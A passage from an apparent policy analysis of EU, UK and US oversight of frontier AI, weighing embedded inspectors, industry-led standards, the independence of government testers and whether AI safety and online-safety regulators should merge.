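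Most of the laboratories are also outside the EU. The EU could demand access for its inspectors as a condition of selling models in Europe, but the American government already objects to foreign rules for its AI companies and would probably object more strongly to foreign officials inside them. Even a willing company might worry that its secrets could reach competitors.

Staffing would also be difficult. If the EU sent six people to each of five developers, it would need 30 specialists, equal to most of the safety unit's current staff. These inspectors would spend every day with the people whose work they were judging, and might hope to be hired by them. Rotating inspectors between companies would reduce this danger, but they would be less familiar with each company's systems and therefore less useful. The EU could start more cheaply by sending inspectors only during the final tests of the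 most capable models.

### The case for lighter oversight

Some developers want governments to do less of this work. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour industry-led safety standards. They argue that companies can develop good practices quickly, alongside government oversight, and so address cybersecurity risks without a "race to the bottom" on safety.

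Part of the argument is that developers usually see a new ability or kind of failure first, so they can change their tests within weeks, while a legislature may need years to change a law. The AI Act's computation threshold is an example of a rule becoming outdated. Martino Lena wants more scrutiny of developers but also doubts that regulators should try to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast.

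Another argument is economic. If strict rules delay products in Europe and other countries don't adopt similar rules, European firms may pay for safety measures that their competitors skip. According to Uuk, Virkkunen replies that regulation can build the trust on which innovation depends. Both effects are plausible, and they may apply to different products. A hospital might buy more AI tools if it trusted the tests, while for a small software firm the rules might only add paperwork.

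Industry standards do least to prevent the race that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want to avoid. If four developers each spend three months testing a new model and a fifth releases its own immediately, the fifth gains customers and the others come under pressure to test less. The companies seem to understand this. Axios reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly asked the Trump administration for "an equal playing field", with its framework covering all highly capable models, whether or not their weights were public. That framework was voluntary, so it could not bind a company that chose not to join.

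A government can let industry write much of the detail of the rules and still enforce them, as the EU does with its code. It can also regulate more lightly where mistakes are small and easy to correct. In their joint statement, the ethics group and the scientific advisers favour letting lower-risk applications progress faster, while requiring stronger testing and human oversight for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

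The EU's recent treatment of machinery shows that it is hard to decide what is low-risk. The Digital Omnibus of May 2026 removed machines and their AI safety components from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the EU's separate law on machinery. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but those standards can't give workers protection that the law doesn't provide.

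Removing overlapping rules for machinery was defensible, since one set of rules is easier to follow than two. But legislators could have avoided a gap of up to two years by keeping the old rules in force until the new ones were ready.

### How far should testers be from ministers?

People who test AI for a government may find things that the government doesn't want to hear. A new model might be a national success and also dangerous, or a warning might upset an ally. The argument for independence is that if the testers' superiors can rewrite or delay the findings, or replace the testers, the public has less reason to believe a reassuring report, even if no minister has ever interfered.

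| Body | Who can change its task | Who decides whether to punish a company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | EU legislators, for its duties under the AI Act | The Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers | Nobody in the institute |
| US centre | The Commerce Department and the White House | Nobody in the centre |
| Ofcom, an independent regulator of online safety | The UK Parliament | Ofcom |

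A law protects a Commission unit, but the unit's political leaders have aims for AI besides safety. On 16 September von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how to support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). Within a month it was public that the Commission had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Talking to companies while investigating them isn't improper, and a discussion about slowing down might do more good than a fine. But a company could use such a meeting to complain about its case to the Commission's president.

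The choice of an AI envoy drew more open criticism. In June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chair of the German industrial company Siemens, a few weeks after Siemens helped roll back parts of the AI Act. According to *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (Stan, 2026), critics said this gave industry lobbyists influence over policy. Snabe's task is to promote AI in industry, and there is no evidence that he has any say in cases against model providers. The appointment is therefore a good reason to worry about who shapes the rules, but weak evidence that industry influences their enforcement.

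Ministries can act quickly on their institutes' findings, as Britain's prime minister did in November when he published the institute's warning letter. But British ministers also dropped bias as a subject of the institute's work with a single announcement, and the Trump administration has changed the American centre's purpose and leadership with similar ease. The two bodies have fared very differently despite their similar legal positions, which suggests that a ministry's institute is about as independent as its current ministers want.

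None of the governments compared here has given the testing of advanced models to an independent agency. Such an agency might work like Ofcom does in online safety. Ofcom can open a case without a minister's permission, and ministers cannot drop its cases. But an agency with narrow powers may need new legislation whenever the technology changes, as Ofcom found with the separate Grok service. An independent agency might also have less access to secret intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks than an institute inside government.

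Agencies are never fully independent of ministers, who usually appoint their leaders and influence their budgets. In the EU, legislators would have to amend the AI Act to move enforcement out of the Commission, and case law limits how much discretion they can give an agency. Creating an agency could take years, and the current staff might leave in the meantime.

Some of the benefits could come sooner if the Commission had to publish a reply to each alert from the AI Act's scientific panel within, say, 30 days. Outsiders could then see when it had rejected a warning and why. The Commission could leave out details that would help an attacker. Britain and the United States could protect their testers by giving them a legal right to publish and requiring ministers to give reasons for dismissing a director.

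### Should AI safety and online safety share one body?

The best argument for a single body is that the EU regulates ChatGPT twice, as a model and as a service, when a harm may arise from the two together. For example, a model might flatter users only slightly, but a service that remembers them and sends reminders could expose millions of lonely teenagers to that flattery every evening. Model testers may consider the flattery too mild to matter, while online-safety staff may not know that the developer could reduce it by changing the training.

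Böswald proposes connecting the two teams without merging them. According to Uuk's summary of her paper, she sees the DSA as the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as those to elections and minors. But the DSA doesn't regulate how companies train models, so the AI Act is still necessary. Documents a provider prepares under the AI Act can inform the DSA risk assessment but cannot replace it.

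The Commission's structure supports her argument. The AI Office and the DSA team already belong to one department, yet it is still unclear which of them would lead on ChatGPT. Joint projects like those of France's INESIA can bring specialists together without a merger, and a merger would not create the legal duty that is missing for small companion apps.

Opponents of a single body say the sciences involved are too different. Judging whether a model could help someone grow a virus requires biologists and perhaps a laboratory, while finding out whether a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier requires surveys and months of observation. This is a good argument for separate specialist teams but a weaker one for separate organisations. Britain's institute has studied both biological risks and emotional reliance on AI, and both kinds of research involve running many conversations with models.

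The more serious danger is that one kind of work crowds out the other, which could happen in either direction. Online harms produce a steady stream of victims who need help immediately. Singapore's Online Safety Commission received about eight reports a day in its first two months. The EU has roughly 75 times Singapore's population, so the same rate would mean about 600 reports a day. If each took an official half a day, the EU would need 300 officials for this work, about twice the staff of the AI Office. A director under pressure from victims would find it hard to keep specialists working on the risk of a biological attack that might never happen.

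Experts on advanced AI may neglect online harms. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by an independent group of experts, aims to help the EU prepare for AI that could transform its economy and society. It excludes child safety and AI's effects on the information ecosystem from its scope, though it calls both subjects important and urgent. That is reasonable for a strategy that can't cover everything, but the same choice in a public body with one budget would leave children with less protection.

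The AI Act's Advisory Forum, in which companies and civil society advise the Commission, faces a small version of this choice. At its meeting on 16 November, members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for their advice, according to Uuk. The forum can study both if it has time. An enforcement body would need firmer protection for each subject, such as separate budgets and a limit on how long staff can be moved from one to the other. National authorities could handle complaints from individuals and pass on the patterns they noticed, so that model testers could concentrate on testing.
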